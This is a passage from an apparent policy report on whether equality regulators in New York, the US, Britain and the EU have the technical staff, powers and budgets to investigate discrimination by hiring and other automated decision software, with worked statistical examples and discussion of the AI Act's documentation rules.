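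A far better department could have found every fault in the 32 companies' audits and still learned nothing about employers that published no audit. An investigator who wants to challenge an employer's claim that the law does not cover its tool has to interview recruiters and watch them work to find out how they use it. Even after a successful investigation, an employer could publish a correct impact ratio of 0.6 and continue to use the tool as before.

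### The department's reply and its new technical staff

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This was a weak defence, because it had hardly looked for any, and most of the test callers who tried to report violations had not reached it. It still accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it promised to train staff, keep better records of complaints, monitor the yearly audits and consult the technology office. It also agreed to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools, which could help with disputes over whether the law applies.

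The department declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Counting the accepted recommendations understates the importance of these refusals. Better training will help the department handle the cases it receives, but most people rejected by an unlawful tool will never complain to it.

The department has since changed considerably, though mostly for other reasons. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to companies, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission and favours aggressive enforcement. The mayor has given the department more money and staff, and it now has a Research and Analytics Division. In October 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers,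 NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

In August 2026 the department advertised for a *Technologist* (2026) to join the division, at a salary of $98,159 to $128,995. The job is close to what an equality body would need. The technologist helps investigators and lawyers decide which data and documents to request, talks to companies' technical staff to make sure the companies provide them, and checks whether companies' claims are true. The department prefers candidates who can read source code, make statistical inferences from samples and translate legal concepts into data. It does not ask for experience building machine-learning models. The advertisement refers to consumer and worker protection laws in general and does not mention Local Law 144.

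The division's first big success concerned pay. In September 2026 the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million for violating the city's laws on delivery workers, and Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division helped to recover the money. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026) explains that the investigation began with complaints from dozens of workers. The department then found many more violations by analysing detailed pay data, so the settlement covers more than 260,000 people. The department is now working with a workers' organisation and the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a group at Princeton University, on software that lets workers send it their trip and earnings data directly. The division will lead this work, and the department will no longer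 have to wait for workers to notice that DoorDash has underpaid them.

An equality body could use the same approach to turn a few complaints into evidence about everyone an automated decision system has affected. The law on delivery workers sets a minimum rate of pay, so an analyst can compare each worker's pay with that rate and calculate what the company owes. Local Law 144, however, sets no minimum impact ratio, so the division could use its skills to find missing, outdated or badly conducted audits, but it could not order an employer to stop using a tool just because it selects far fewer women than men. The city council has ordered a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

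## The American and British commissions: technical capacity under changing policy and tight budgets

New York City's consumer department began building a technical team only after its enforcement of the hiring-software law went badly. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) set up a central office of data analysts in 2018. In 2025 a new administration told the EEOC to stop pursuing disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, although this was the kind of discrimination for which it most needed the analysts. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) kept its mandate and wanted to examine automated decision systems, but it had very little money.

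### The EEOC's analysts and its AI initiative

Victoria Lipnic, a Republican acting chair, created the Office of Enterprise and Data Analytics. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Plans Office Reorganization in Latest Trump-Era Shift* (2025), the office collected the yearly reports in which companies with at least 100 employees disclose their workers' sex, race and ethnicity. An investigator can use these reports to see, for example, that one warehouse employs far fewer women than similar warehouses nearby, even if nobody has complained.

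According to Seyfarth, one division of the newly opened office supported systemic investigations, which concern practices affecting many workers, and taught field offices to analyse data. In Bloomberg Law's *Machine Learning Deployed to Help EEOC Predict Discrimination*, the chief data officer, Haffer, described a "team of social scientists and data scientists". They were general analysts rather than specialists in testing other organisations' software. The EEOC hoped to predict which groups of workers in which industries were likely to face discrimination, and then tell them about their rights.

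Other staff did not always know what such a team could do for them. An evaluation by the EEOC Office of Inspector General found that they were largely unaware of the difference between reporting, which counts what has happened, and predictive analytics, which estimates what is likely to happen.

In October 2021 the EEOC (2021) launched an initiative on AI in hiring and other employment decisions. Charlotte Burrows, then its chair, planned an internal working group, meetings with interested parties, research into how employers used such tools, and guidance. The EEOC had been studying the subject since at least 2016, and its systemic investigators received extensive training on AI in 2021. In 2022 and 2023 it published guidance on how disability law and the Civil Rights Act apply to hiring software.

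### iTutorGroup: an applicant exposes the rule

The EEOC's best-known software case required almost no analysis. iTutorGroup hired thousands of people in the United States each year to teach English online to students in China. A woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview, HR Dive reported.

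She had carried out a small controlled experiment. A single pair of applications would prove little about a human recruiter, whose mood might have changed between them, but a fixed rule gives the same result for the same application every time. Testers can also find the exact cut-off by submitting more applications that differ only in age. If the software accepts a woman of 40 and rejects one of 56, the lowest rejected age is one of the 16 ages from 41 to 56. A tester who always tries the middle of the remaining range will find it with four more applications.

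The EEOC alleged that the software rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Seyfarth pointed out that the complaint described only an application form that asked for dates of birth and a program that rejected people above a certain age, although many journalists called this an AI case. As with the Finnish credit score, anyone who knew the rule could see the discrimination.

The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022 on behalf of more than 200 rejected applicants. The court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the parties planned to gather evidence in two phases. The first would cover whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors, whom the age discrimination law does not protect, and the second would cover the people the software had rejected. The parties settled in August 2023,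 before examining the software.

iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000, or roughly $1,800 per applicant. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it starts again, it may not ask for a date of birth before making a job offer.

A woman rejected by the hypothetical parcel company could remove the career break from her application, apply again and get an interview. This would expose the rule about breaks, but to show that the rule disadvantages women, she would need figures on how many men and women it affects.

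### The reversal of 2025

American law calls intentional discrimination "disparate treatment". Its term "disparate impact" roughly corresponds to indirect discrimination in European law. iTutorGroup's age limit was disparate treatment, while a complaint about the parcel company's rule would rely on disparate impact.

In January 2025, days after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website. In April, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which instructed federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing disparate-impact rules. National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025) explains that the order also required the EEOC's chair to review every pending investigation and lawsuit that relied on disparate impact.

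In an internal memo on 15 September, the EEOC told its staff to close all complaints based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month, with limited exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The workers would receive a letter allowing them to sue within 90 days. If a complaint also alleged intentional discrimination, staff would investigate only that allegation. According to the law firm Benesch, investigators who thought they could pursue a disparate-impact complaint as disparate treatment had until 19 September to ask a district director for permission. They therefore had four days to find evidence of intent in files they had opened to investigate disparate impact.

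One of the closed complaints came from Leah Cross, an Amazon driver, who said that delivery quotas left drivers no time to use a toilet and that this was worse for women. She complained in May 2023. The EEOC interviewed her in January 2025 and dismissed her complaint that September. She has sued the EEOC, arguing that the law requires it to investigate such complaints. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) calls it unlikely that one worker's lawsuit will change priorities set by an executive order.

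Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which the order could not repeal. But they lose an investigator who can demand the employer's records, and they must find a lawyer willing to pay for a statistician. A future commission could revive disparate-impact enforcement, but by then most of these workers will have missed their 90-day deadline to sue.

The administration has since gone further. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on rejecting applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also sent the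 White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, probably the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360 does not expect the withdrawal to take long (*EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

### The case against disparate impact, and what it would require

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that the guidelines push employers towards hiring by race. An employer that fears a lawsuit over its figures can make them look better by preferring some applicants because of their race, which is itself disparate treatment. This is a real risk, especially where an employer treats a threshold for selection rates as a quota. But an employer can also respond by removing a requirement unrelated to the job. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, defends disparate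 impact on the ground that employers should have to show that a screening tool measures what the job requires.

Under the office's interpretation, a practice would be unlawful only if it made intentional discrimination significantly likely. An employer could defend it as rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The worker would have to show that the particular practice caused the difference and that a less harmful alternative would work equally well.

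These requirements would make technical skill more important for the few claims that survived. At the parcel company, 250 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women got interviews. To measure how much of this gap comes from the deduction for career breaks, an analyst would recalculate everyone's score without the deduction and again pick the 400 highest scores. If 210 men and 190 women then got interviews, the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 4, so the deduction would account for 16 of the 20 points. To test a milder deduction as an alternative, the analyst would need records of which past employees stayed, and would have to check whether it predicted this equally well. A worker could not do either analysis without the employer's data.

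### What are analysts worth when policy rules out their cases?

On 15 September 2025, the same day as the memo on complaints, acting chair Andrea Lucas signed a letter to Congress announcing that the EEOC would dissolve its data office. The agency would move that work to the offices responsible for information technology, field programmes, legal work and finance. Lucas gave efficiency as the reason and promised no staff cuts, so the shared date may be a coincidence.

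Dispersing analysts can have advantages. In the Dutch childcare inquiry, the hardest decisions were about which groups to compare, and an analyst who sits beside a lawyer is well placed to help with those. But analysts working alone have nobody to check their calculations, and even the Dutch team's outside readers missed several mistakes. A finance or technology office may also give the EEOC's analysts other work.

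The EEOC still has uses for these experts' skills. David Cohen, whose firm advises employers on pay, told Bloomberg Law that the office's experts had supported both disparate-treatment and disparate-impact cases. The EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) says that lawsuits over diversity programmes will often need expert witnesses and large sets of data on whom employers selected. The EEOC also went to court to make a supermarket chain with more than 80 locations hand over data for an investigation into whether it had excluded non-Hispanic applicants. The agency raised its spending on litigation support from $1.7 million in 2025 to $2.5 million in 2026.

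An analyst can calculate the same selection rates in these cases as in a disparate-impact case, but here they serve as evidence that somebody intended to discriminate, alongside emails, written policies and witness testimony. This approach works poorly for software, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The policy therefore excludes most of the cases in which statistics are indispensable and keeps those in which other evidence of intent may exist. An EEOC analyst could still find that the parcel company's software rejects women more often, but the EEOC would not act on that finding without evidence of intent.

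The EEOC also has fewer staff. Its staff union, AFGE, reports 2,246 full-time posts for the 2024 fiscal year, and the figures for later years come from the EEOC's budget request.

| Fiscal year | Full-time posts | New complaints against private and state or local employers | Complaints per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,246 | 88,531 | 39 |
| 2025 | 2,027 | 88,201 | 44 |
| 2026 | 1,803 | 88,201 (estimate) | 49 |
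| 2027 (requested) | 1,850 | 88,201 (estimate) | 48 |

The EEOC's budget request for 2027 was $455 million, slightly more than the $435 million for 2026. Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026) reported that House Republicans proposed $379.5 million instead. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 substantive lawsuits in the 2026 fiscal year, or about one for every 900 new complaints. Analysts can therefore contribute far more by helping investigators sort and resolve complaints than by preparing evidence for trials.

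### The British commission's money

The EHRC started work in 2007 with a budget of about £70 million. By 2016 the government had cut this to about £17 million, and the amount has barely changed since. Prices have risen by roughly 40 per cent in that time, so the budget now buys what about £12 million bought in 2016. The EHRC has lost more than four fifths of its purchasing power since 2007. It employs roughly 200 people, fewer than half as many as in its early years.

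The EHRC's responsibilities have grown in the meantime, as its *Strategic Plan 2025–28* points out. The plan identifies AI as a source of both opportunities and threats, but the EHRC has to divide its attention between AI and many other issues. Its *Annual report and accounts 2024–25* has a four-page chapter on digital services and AI, alongside chapters on the workplace, children, health and social care.

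In 2024 the EHRC told the government that it lacked the resources to regulate AI as it would like. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*, the EHRC compared the danger with the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers because faulty accounting software showed money missing. The comparison is partly apt because much of the harm came from people in authority accepting an organisation's assurance that its software worked, although Horizon was not an AI system and discrimination was not the main issue.

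Mary-Ann Stephenson, the EHRC's chair, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle in regulating AI. "There is a great deal more that we would like to do" with more resources, she said (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). In its newsletter, the EHRC said that regulators needed expertise as well as resources.

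### Monitoring public bodies

In *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence* (2022), the EHRC promised to work with about 30 local authorities to understand how they used AI in services such as benefit payments. It was worried that automated systems were wrongly flagging certain families as likely fraudsters. It also planned to look at facial recognition, and expected to report its first findings early in 2023.

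The results the EHRC has publicised since then are mostly advice. In March 2025, Yara Ali-Adib, a solicitor at the EHRC, gave discrimination lawyers a presentation titled *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*. Her examples of the EHRC's work on AI were a ten-step guide for public bodies, six case studies on how councils can meet their equality duties when they buy and use AI, and guidance on equality and data protection. The EHRC wrote the last of these with the Information Commissioner's Office (Britain's data protection regulator) and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

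Advice costs little and can reach councils that would never face an investigation, but it does not show whether a council's software flags some families more often than others. Finding that out would require repeating the Dutch childcare inquiry on the scale of one council. Councils hold much less data than a national tax authority, so a single analyst could probably handle several councils a year. Many councils may not hold good data on ethnic origin, but learning that would also have been useful.

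British law makes part of this work easier. The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people with protected characteristics. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached this duty when it trialled live facial recognition without checking whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. Ali-Adib concludes that a public body cannot delegate the duty to the manufacturer or rely on broad assurances, and that the duty applies just as strictly to a trial.

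A lawyer can therefore win a case against a public body by showing that it failed to find out whether its software discriminates, without proving that the software does. This is much stricter than the Dutch approach to the exam software, where the Institute did not blame the university for relying on the supplier's information. But the duty covers how a decision is made, not the result. After *Bridges*, a careful police force will commission a test, and the EHRC will then need someone who can tell whether the test was good. The duty also applies mainly to public bodies, so it does not help a job applicant rejected by a private company's software.

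### Manjang v Uber Eats

The EHRC's best-known case about AI concerned a private company, Uber Eats. Its app asked Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, to photograph himself so that facial recognition software could confirm his identity. The company removed him from the app in 2021 after a failed check. He claimed that the software discriminated against him because of his race, and the EHRC helped pay for his case. The parties settled in 2024, and Uber Eats did not admit liability.

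An analyst could have explained to a tribunal that an error rate that looks tiny for one photograph may be serious for someone who takes hundreds. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 photographs of white couriers and 1 in 100 photographs of Black couriers. The supplier could truthfully call it at least 99 per cent accurate for both groups. But if couriers can lose their job over one failed check, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one wrongful rejection during the year. A courier who takes five photographs a week for 48 weeks goes through 240 checks. If the errors are independent, that chance is 21 per cent for a white courier and 91 per cent for a Black courier.

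Because the case settled, no tribunal ruled on whether the software worked less well for Black couriers, and the next courier who makes a similar claim will have to gather the technical evidence again. Settling was probably reasonable for Manjang, who had waited years and risked losing, but the EHRC had spent scarce money on a case that left no precedent. The EEOC had more control in the iTutorGroup case because it was the claimant, and it obtained a public court order that binds the company until at least 2028.

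### What experts add to the cost of a claim

Ali-Adib told the discrimination lawyers that cases about AI are still rare in Britain, and suggested that this may be because they are risky and expensive. Technical specialists such as data scientists may have to analyse the tool, which adds to the cost, though she gave no figure.

The cost matters more because people bring these claims in the Employment Tribunal, which does not normally order the losing side to pay the winner's costs. Suppose a courier claims £10,000, and a data scientist charges £120 an hour and needs 60 hours to study the company's records and write a report. The report would cost £7,200, leaving £2,800 to pay a lawyer even if the courier won the full amount. In courts that do award costs, the courier might recover the £7,200 after winning, but could have to pay for the company's experts after losing.

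Experts are only one of the expenses that Ali-Adib lists. Costs can also rise because a system's supplier, owner and user are in different countries, or because a multinational company raises every possible legal point until the claimant runs out of money. A data scientist on the EHRC's staff would not help with either problem, and might not replace the outside expert, since a court could give less weight to a witness employed by the organisation paying for the claim. The data scientist would be more useful earlier, when the EHRC decides which claims to fund. Spending a few days reading a company's explanation could prevent the EHRC from funding a hopeless case or rejecting a strong one.

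### Analysts without the policy, or the policy without the money?

The EEOC's 2026 budget is about $1.30 per person in the United States, while the EHRC's is about 25 pence per person in Britain. Unlike the EHRC, the EEOC has to handle tens of thousands of individual complaints a year. But the EHRC covers housing, services and human rights as well as employment, so the comparison, if anything, understates how small its budget is for its remit.

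Even so, a small budget does not fully explain a lack of technical capacity. If a data scientist cost the EHRC £70,000 a year, including overheads, that would be about 0.4 per cent of its budget. The EHRC cannot easily afford the work that a data scientist would generate, such as a long investigation of a company that contests every request for data. An equality body with a tight budget might do best to examine one or two systems a year properly, instead of spreading its effort over 30 councils.

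The American case shows that employing technical staff is not a safeguard in itself. The EEOC had analysts, data and trained investigators, but one executive order and one memo ended most of their work on unintentional discrimination. Agency staff must follow the agency's priorities. Outside researchers could have continued, though they had no power to demand an employer's records. The best argument for keeping analysts through such a period is that the statute still prohibits disparate impact, and a later commission could resume this work much faster with experienced people.

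Governments can also use funding to control equality bodies. The Baring Foundation's *Reform and renewal of the Equality and Human Rights Commission* reports that a workshop on reforming the EHRC treated its independence and its funding as a single problem. A government that dislikes an equality body's investigations can limit them without forbidding them, by freezing the body's budget for ten years.

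The Joint Committee on Human Rights, the parliamentary committee that heard Stephenson, proposed a different solution in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for an AI law and a new regulator because no existing body coordinates the many regulators that deal with AI. The committee had recognised its own need for expertise and appointed Karen Yeung, a professor who works in both a law school and a computer science school, as its adviser. A new regulator could give the EHRC access to a shared pool of experts, but it could also compete with the EHRC for money and staff. The government had two months to respond but had not done so by mid-November.

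## What EU law now requires, and what it leaves out

An executive order and an internal memo ended most of the EEOC's work on unintentional discrimination, and successive British governments let the EHRC's budget lose most of its value. EU governments now have less freedom to treat equality bodies this way, because the two Standards Directives require them to give these bodies enough resources and effective powers of inquiry. The EU's AI Act also gives some equality bodies access to documentation about AI systems. But none of these laws requires an equality body to employ anyone who can examine software.

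### The duty to provide resources

*Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* covers discrimination based on ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, as well as sex discrimination in social security and in access to goods and services. Directive 2024/1500 sets the same standards for sex discrimination at work. Governments had until 19 June 2026 to bring national laws into line with both.

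Under Article 4, each government must provide its equality bodies with the human, technical and financial resources they need to perform all their tasks effectively. The article does not mention software. The directive mentions automated systems only in recital 22, which is part of its preamble. According to this recital, equality bodies should have the resources to use automated systems in their own work and to assess whether such systems comply with equality law.

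An article binds governments, while a recital explains the reasons for the law and helps courts interpret it. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law's preamble, which contains the recitals, has no binding legal force. A government that gives its equality body no means of assessing software therefore does not breach recital 22, though it may breach Article 4.

Suppose an equality body with 25 lawyers asks for money to pay a statistician, and the finance ministry replies that discrimination cases are legal work. The body can answer that investigating complaints is one of its tasks, that some complaints now concern software, and that recital 22 indicates which resources the Council considered necessary. This is a good argument for having technical help but a weaker one for having it in-house, because the ministry could offer to pay for a university contract instead.

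Article 3 leaves staffing decisions to the equality bodies as part of their independence. A rule that each must hire a computer scientist would fit badly with this, and it would waste money at a small institution with few cases about automated decisions. Without such a rule, though, somebody has to show that an equality body is failing at a task because it lacks technical skills, and a body without those skills may not notice the cases it is missing.

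### The power to open an inquiry

Article 8 may prove more useful than Article 4, because investigators often fail for lack of records rather than lack of experts. Article 8 requires governments to let equality bodies inquire into possible discrimination and to give them effective rights to the information and documents they need to establish whether it occurred. It applies to every kind of software, even a rule a manager typed into a spreadsheet. An employer therefore cannot avoid an inquiry, as employers in New York can, by deciding that its program falls outside the law.

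Governments can still limit this power. They may give it to another authority, which then has to tell the equality body about the results only if asked. They may also forbid inquiries while a court is hearing the same case. The power to open an inquiry without a complaint appears only in recital 27. Article 8 is broad enough to include such inquiries, but a government could argue that it requires them only after a complaint. This reading would do the most damage in cases about software, where complaints are rare.

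Article 8 mentions only information and documents. Unlike the Council of Europe's recommendation, it does not mention a right to test systems.

Receiving the records takes some technical skill too. Under recital 49, governments should make sure that equality bodies protect sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin or health. The safeguards it lists include encryption, access controls and replacing names with codes. In the Dutch childcare inquiry, the records stayed on the tax authority's computers, so the authority handled much of their protection. An equality body that takes a company's records away must protect them itself, even if it then pays a university to analyse them.

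### What governments will have to report

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1196* (2026) lists 24 indicators of how well equality bodies function. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1197* (2026) contains the same list for sex discrimination at work. Governments must submit the first data by 19 June 2031, five years after the deadline for the directives, and then every five years.

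The indicators include each equality body's yearly budget, excluding the cost of premises, and its number of employees in full-time equivalents, but not a breakdown of employees by profession. If an equality body with 40 employees replaces two retiring lawyers with data analysts, it will still report 40 employees. The Commission defines technical resources as equipment, premises and utilities, so data analysts count only as human resources.

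Indicator R4 comes closest to measuring technical capacity. Equality bodies use it to rate their own resources as good, sufficient, constrained or highly constrained. One item is "Assessment of automated systems", which they can also mark "not applicable". The indicator has a text box for comments, but no question about which skills the staff have, who assesses the systems, or how many systems they have assessed. Elsewhere in the form, the Commission asks about diplomas, professional experience and training, but only for managers and board members.

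These ratings could easily mislead readers about which equality bodies are better equipped. A body that has never recognised a case as being about software may consider its resources sufficient, while one that employs an analyst and knows how many cases she has no time for may call its own highly constrained.

The form also covers the number of complaints, inquiries and decisions, but not how many concerned automated decisions. In 2031 the Commission will therefore still not know how often such cases arise. That number would help an equality body judge whether it has enough work for a full-time analyst, and it is needed to test the claim that general technical knowledge is usually enough. Two more questions, on how many employees have technical training and how many cases involved software, would have provided most of the missing information.

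Another indicator, which may be more informative, is how often equality bodies get the information they need. They must report whether this happens most of the time, often, less than half of the time or almost never. If most of them answer "almost never", hiring analysts should not be the first priority. But even a very bad result will not lead directly to action, because under recital 46 of the directive the indicators are not meant for ranking countries or making specific recommendations to individual governments.

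### Article 77 of the AI Act

The AI Act treats AI systems largely as products. It places most duties on providers, which develop the systems, and fewer on deployers, the organisations that use them. Each country has one or more market surveillance authorities to enforce the rules. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and monitoring students during exams. The list covers most of the subjects on which European equality bodies have already had cases.

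Article 77 of the *EU AI Act* gives powers to public authorities that supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. In the Act's original version, these authorities could request any documentation that the Act requires for an Annex III system, if they needed it for their work. Each government chooses its authorities and had to publish a list of them by 2 November 2024. Ireland listed nine. An equality body can be listed without technical staff, and the Act gives it no money once it is listed. An equality body that only advises victims might be left off the list, because a government could argue that advising is neither supervision nor enforcement.

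The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of simplifications that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed Article 77. Requests for documentation now go through the market surveillance authority, which must provide it without undue delay and, if necessary, obtain it from the provider or deployer. The amendment also removed the restriction to Annex III systems, and the documentation must now be machine-readable as well as in accessible language.

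The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), one of the nine authorities on Ireland's list, had opposed the new route when it was a proposal. Its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) welcomed the wider scope but warned that market surveillance authorities would become gatekeepers who could delay or refuse requests, or filter the information.

The final text partly addresses this objection. Article 77 leaves an authority's other powers untouched, and recital 36 confirms that the authority can still question a company directly if another law allows this. The harm therefore depends on national law. An equality body with strong powers under Article 8 of the Standards Directives can ask both the company and the market surveillance authority, and compare what they send. If its government has given the power of inquiry to another body, it has to rely on the market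 surveillance authority.

Some requests for documentation will go to the European Commission, because the amended Act makes its AI Office the supervisor of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms. If the Dutch Institute wanted the documentation for Facebook's advertising algorithm, it would probably have to ask the AI Office instead of a Dutch authority.

### Systems without any documentation

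A right to documentation is of little use until someone is required to produce it, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months. It did so partly because technical standards were late and partly because countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2024 | Governments should have listed their Article 77 bodies |
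| 19 June 2026 | National laws should comply with the Standards Directives |
| 27 July 2026 | The amended Article 77 takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for providers and deployers of Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |
| 19 June 2031 | Governments send the Commission the first data on equality bodies |

Older systems for private companies may never have to comply. The Act applies to a high-risk system put on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Because the date of the first sale counts, a provider that sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 can sell the same design to new customers in 2029 without writing the required documentation. If the provider has updated the program in the meantime, an equality body may need technical advice on whether the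 change was significant.

The Act also leaves out much of the simple software that equality bodies have dealt with. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the definition of an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's preamble excludes rules written entirely by people, such as the parcel company's deduction for career breaks and the Dutch tax authority's practice of checking large allowances. This is a large gap because, as Xenidis observed, European public authorities seem to use fixed rules more than machine learning. Equality bodies can still investigate fixed rules under Article 8.

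Even complete documentation would not have answered the Institute's main question in the childcare case, which was what had happened to more than half a million parents. Documentation describes how a provider built and tested a system. High-risk systems must also automatically log their operation, and these logs would help. But the Act requires them to be kept for a minimum of only six months, unless other laws require longer, and in 2021 the Institute was requesting records from 2014.

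### What reading the documentation involves

*How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains to equality bodies what they can learn from a provider's file. Equinet published the guide, and Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency paid for it. Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, wrote it before the change to Article 77, but most of his advice on the documentation still applies.

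Under the Act, providers mostly assess their own systems. Mittelstadt considers this weaker oversight than an outside assessment, so he thinks it especially important that equality bodies read the results. Annex IV lists what the provider's technical documentation must contain. The most useful items for an equality body are the origin and selection of the training data, what the system is designed to optimise, the test reports, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. The provider must also explain why its performance measures are appropriate.

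An equality body can skip much of the rest, such as the measures against hackers, but it should pay close attention to how the provider decides which biases matter. Mittelstadt notes that the Act does not define bias, and that the standards under development concern bias "unwanted" by the provider and deployer. He gives the example of a program that has learned to associate career breaks with poor job performance and so marks down applicants who took parental leave. A provider may not have looked for this effect, or may have found it and decided the association was useful. Mittelstadt also warns that a provider may ignore people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as older women.

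Technical standards will determine much of what these files contain. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so most will probably follow them. Mittelstadt expects the standards to offer methods for measuring bias but not to specify when a difference between groups is unlawful. An equality body may also have to pay to read them. In 2024 the Court of Justice ordered free access to four other standards, but it was unclear whether the AI standards would also have to be free.

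An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A provider tests a recruitment program on 200 men and 200 women, half of whom are suitable for the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants accepted | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Unsuitable applicants rejected | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

The program is right about 80 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women, so the provider can truthfully report that it is equally accurate for both. But it rejects 30 per cent of the suitable women and only 10 per cent of the suitable men. Its mistakes about men mostly let unsuitable candidates through, while its mistakes about women mostly keep suitable ones out. This differs from the dispute over COMPAS, where the groups reoffended at different rates, because here the same share of men and women are suitable.

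Anyone who has the whole table can find the problem with a calculator. If the file says only that "accuracy is 80 per cent for both sexes", a reader has to know that accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, and ask for the number of each. They should also ask how the provider decided who was suitable. If the provider relied on old ratings by managers who undervalued women, even the full table may make the program look better than it is.

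IHREC considered the right to documentation in accessible language very important, because experts in law and human rights may be unable to use a highly technical file. It also wanted equality bodies to be able to choose raw material instead. Clear language helps, but it cannot replace expertise. The sentence about 80 per cent is clear, but the disadvantage shows up only in the table. The new requirement for machine-readable files would let an analyst recalculate the results in minutes, but it does little for an office where nobody can use them.

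An analyst may not be able to go back to the original data either. Under the new Article 4a, providers may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. This could solve a problem like that of the Amsterdam university, which would not normally have recorded its students' skin colour. But the provider must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An equality body that questions the test two years later may find only the summary the provider chose to write.

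### The expertise of market surveillance authorities

The AI Act sets much stricter requirements for the staff of market surveillance authorities. Article 70, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires governments to ensure that these authorities permanently have enough staff who understand AI technologies, data and computing in depth. These staff must also know about data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Governments must review these needs every year.

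The Act requires market surveillance authorities to have staff who understand fundamental rights, but it does not require Article 77 bodies, including equality bodies that read the same files, to have staff who understand AI. IHREC argued that being listed under Article 77 gives equality bodies new work and that governments should fund it reliably. This is supported by Recital 21 of Directive 2024/1499, under which governments should keep resources sufficient when they give equality bodies new powers.

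The unequal requirements may be deliberate, because Article 77 also lets equality bodies use the market surveillance authority's experts. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, an Article 77 body can make a reasoned request for a test of a high-risk system. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that requested it.

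### Do these tests make in-house staff unnecessary?

There is a good case for leaving the technical work to market surveillance authorities. Testing a complicated system takes specialists and equipment that a small equality body would rarely have enough work for. A market surveillance authority can use them for every kind of AI system, from recruitment software to medical devices. It can also demand more from a provider than most equality bodies can, including the source code if other ways of checking the system have been insufficient.

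A test by a separate authority might also look more impartial than the statistics the Dutch Institute produced for its own judgments. Belgian courts might accept it more readily than evidence Unia had gathered for a lawsuit.

This could have helped in the Amsterdam exam case, since Annex III lists monitoring students for cheating as a high-risk use. If the Act had fully applied to Proctorio at the time, the Institute could have asked for its test reports, instead of hearing about an audit that nobody was allowed to read. If the reports had not shown how often the software failed people with darker skin, the Institute could have asked for a test.

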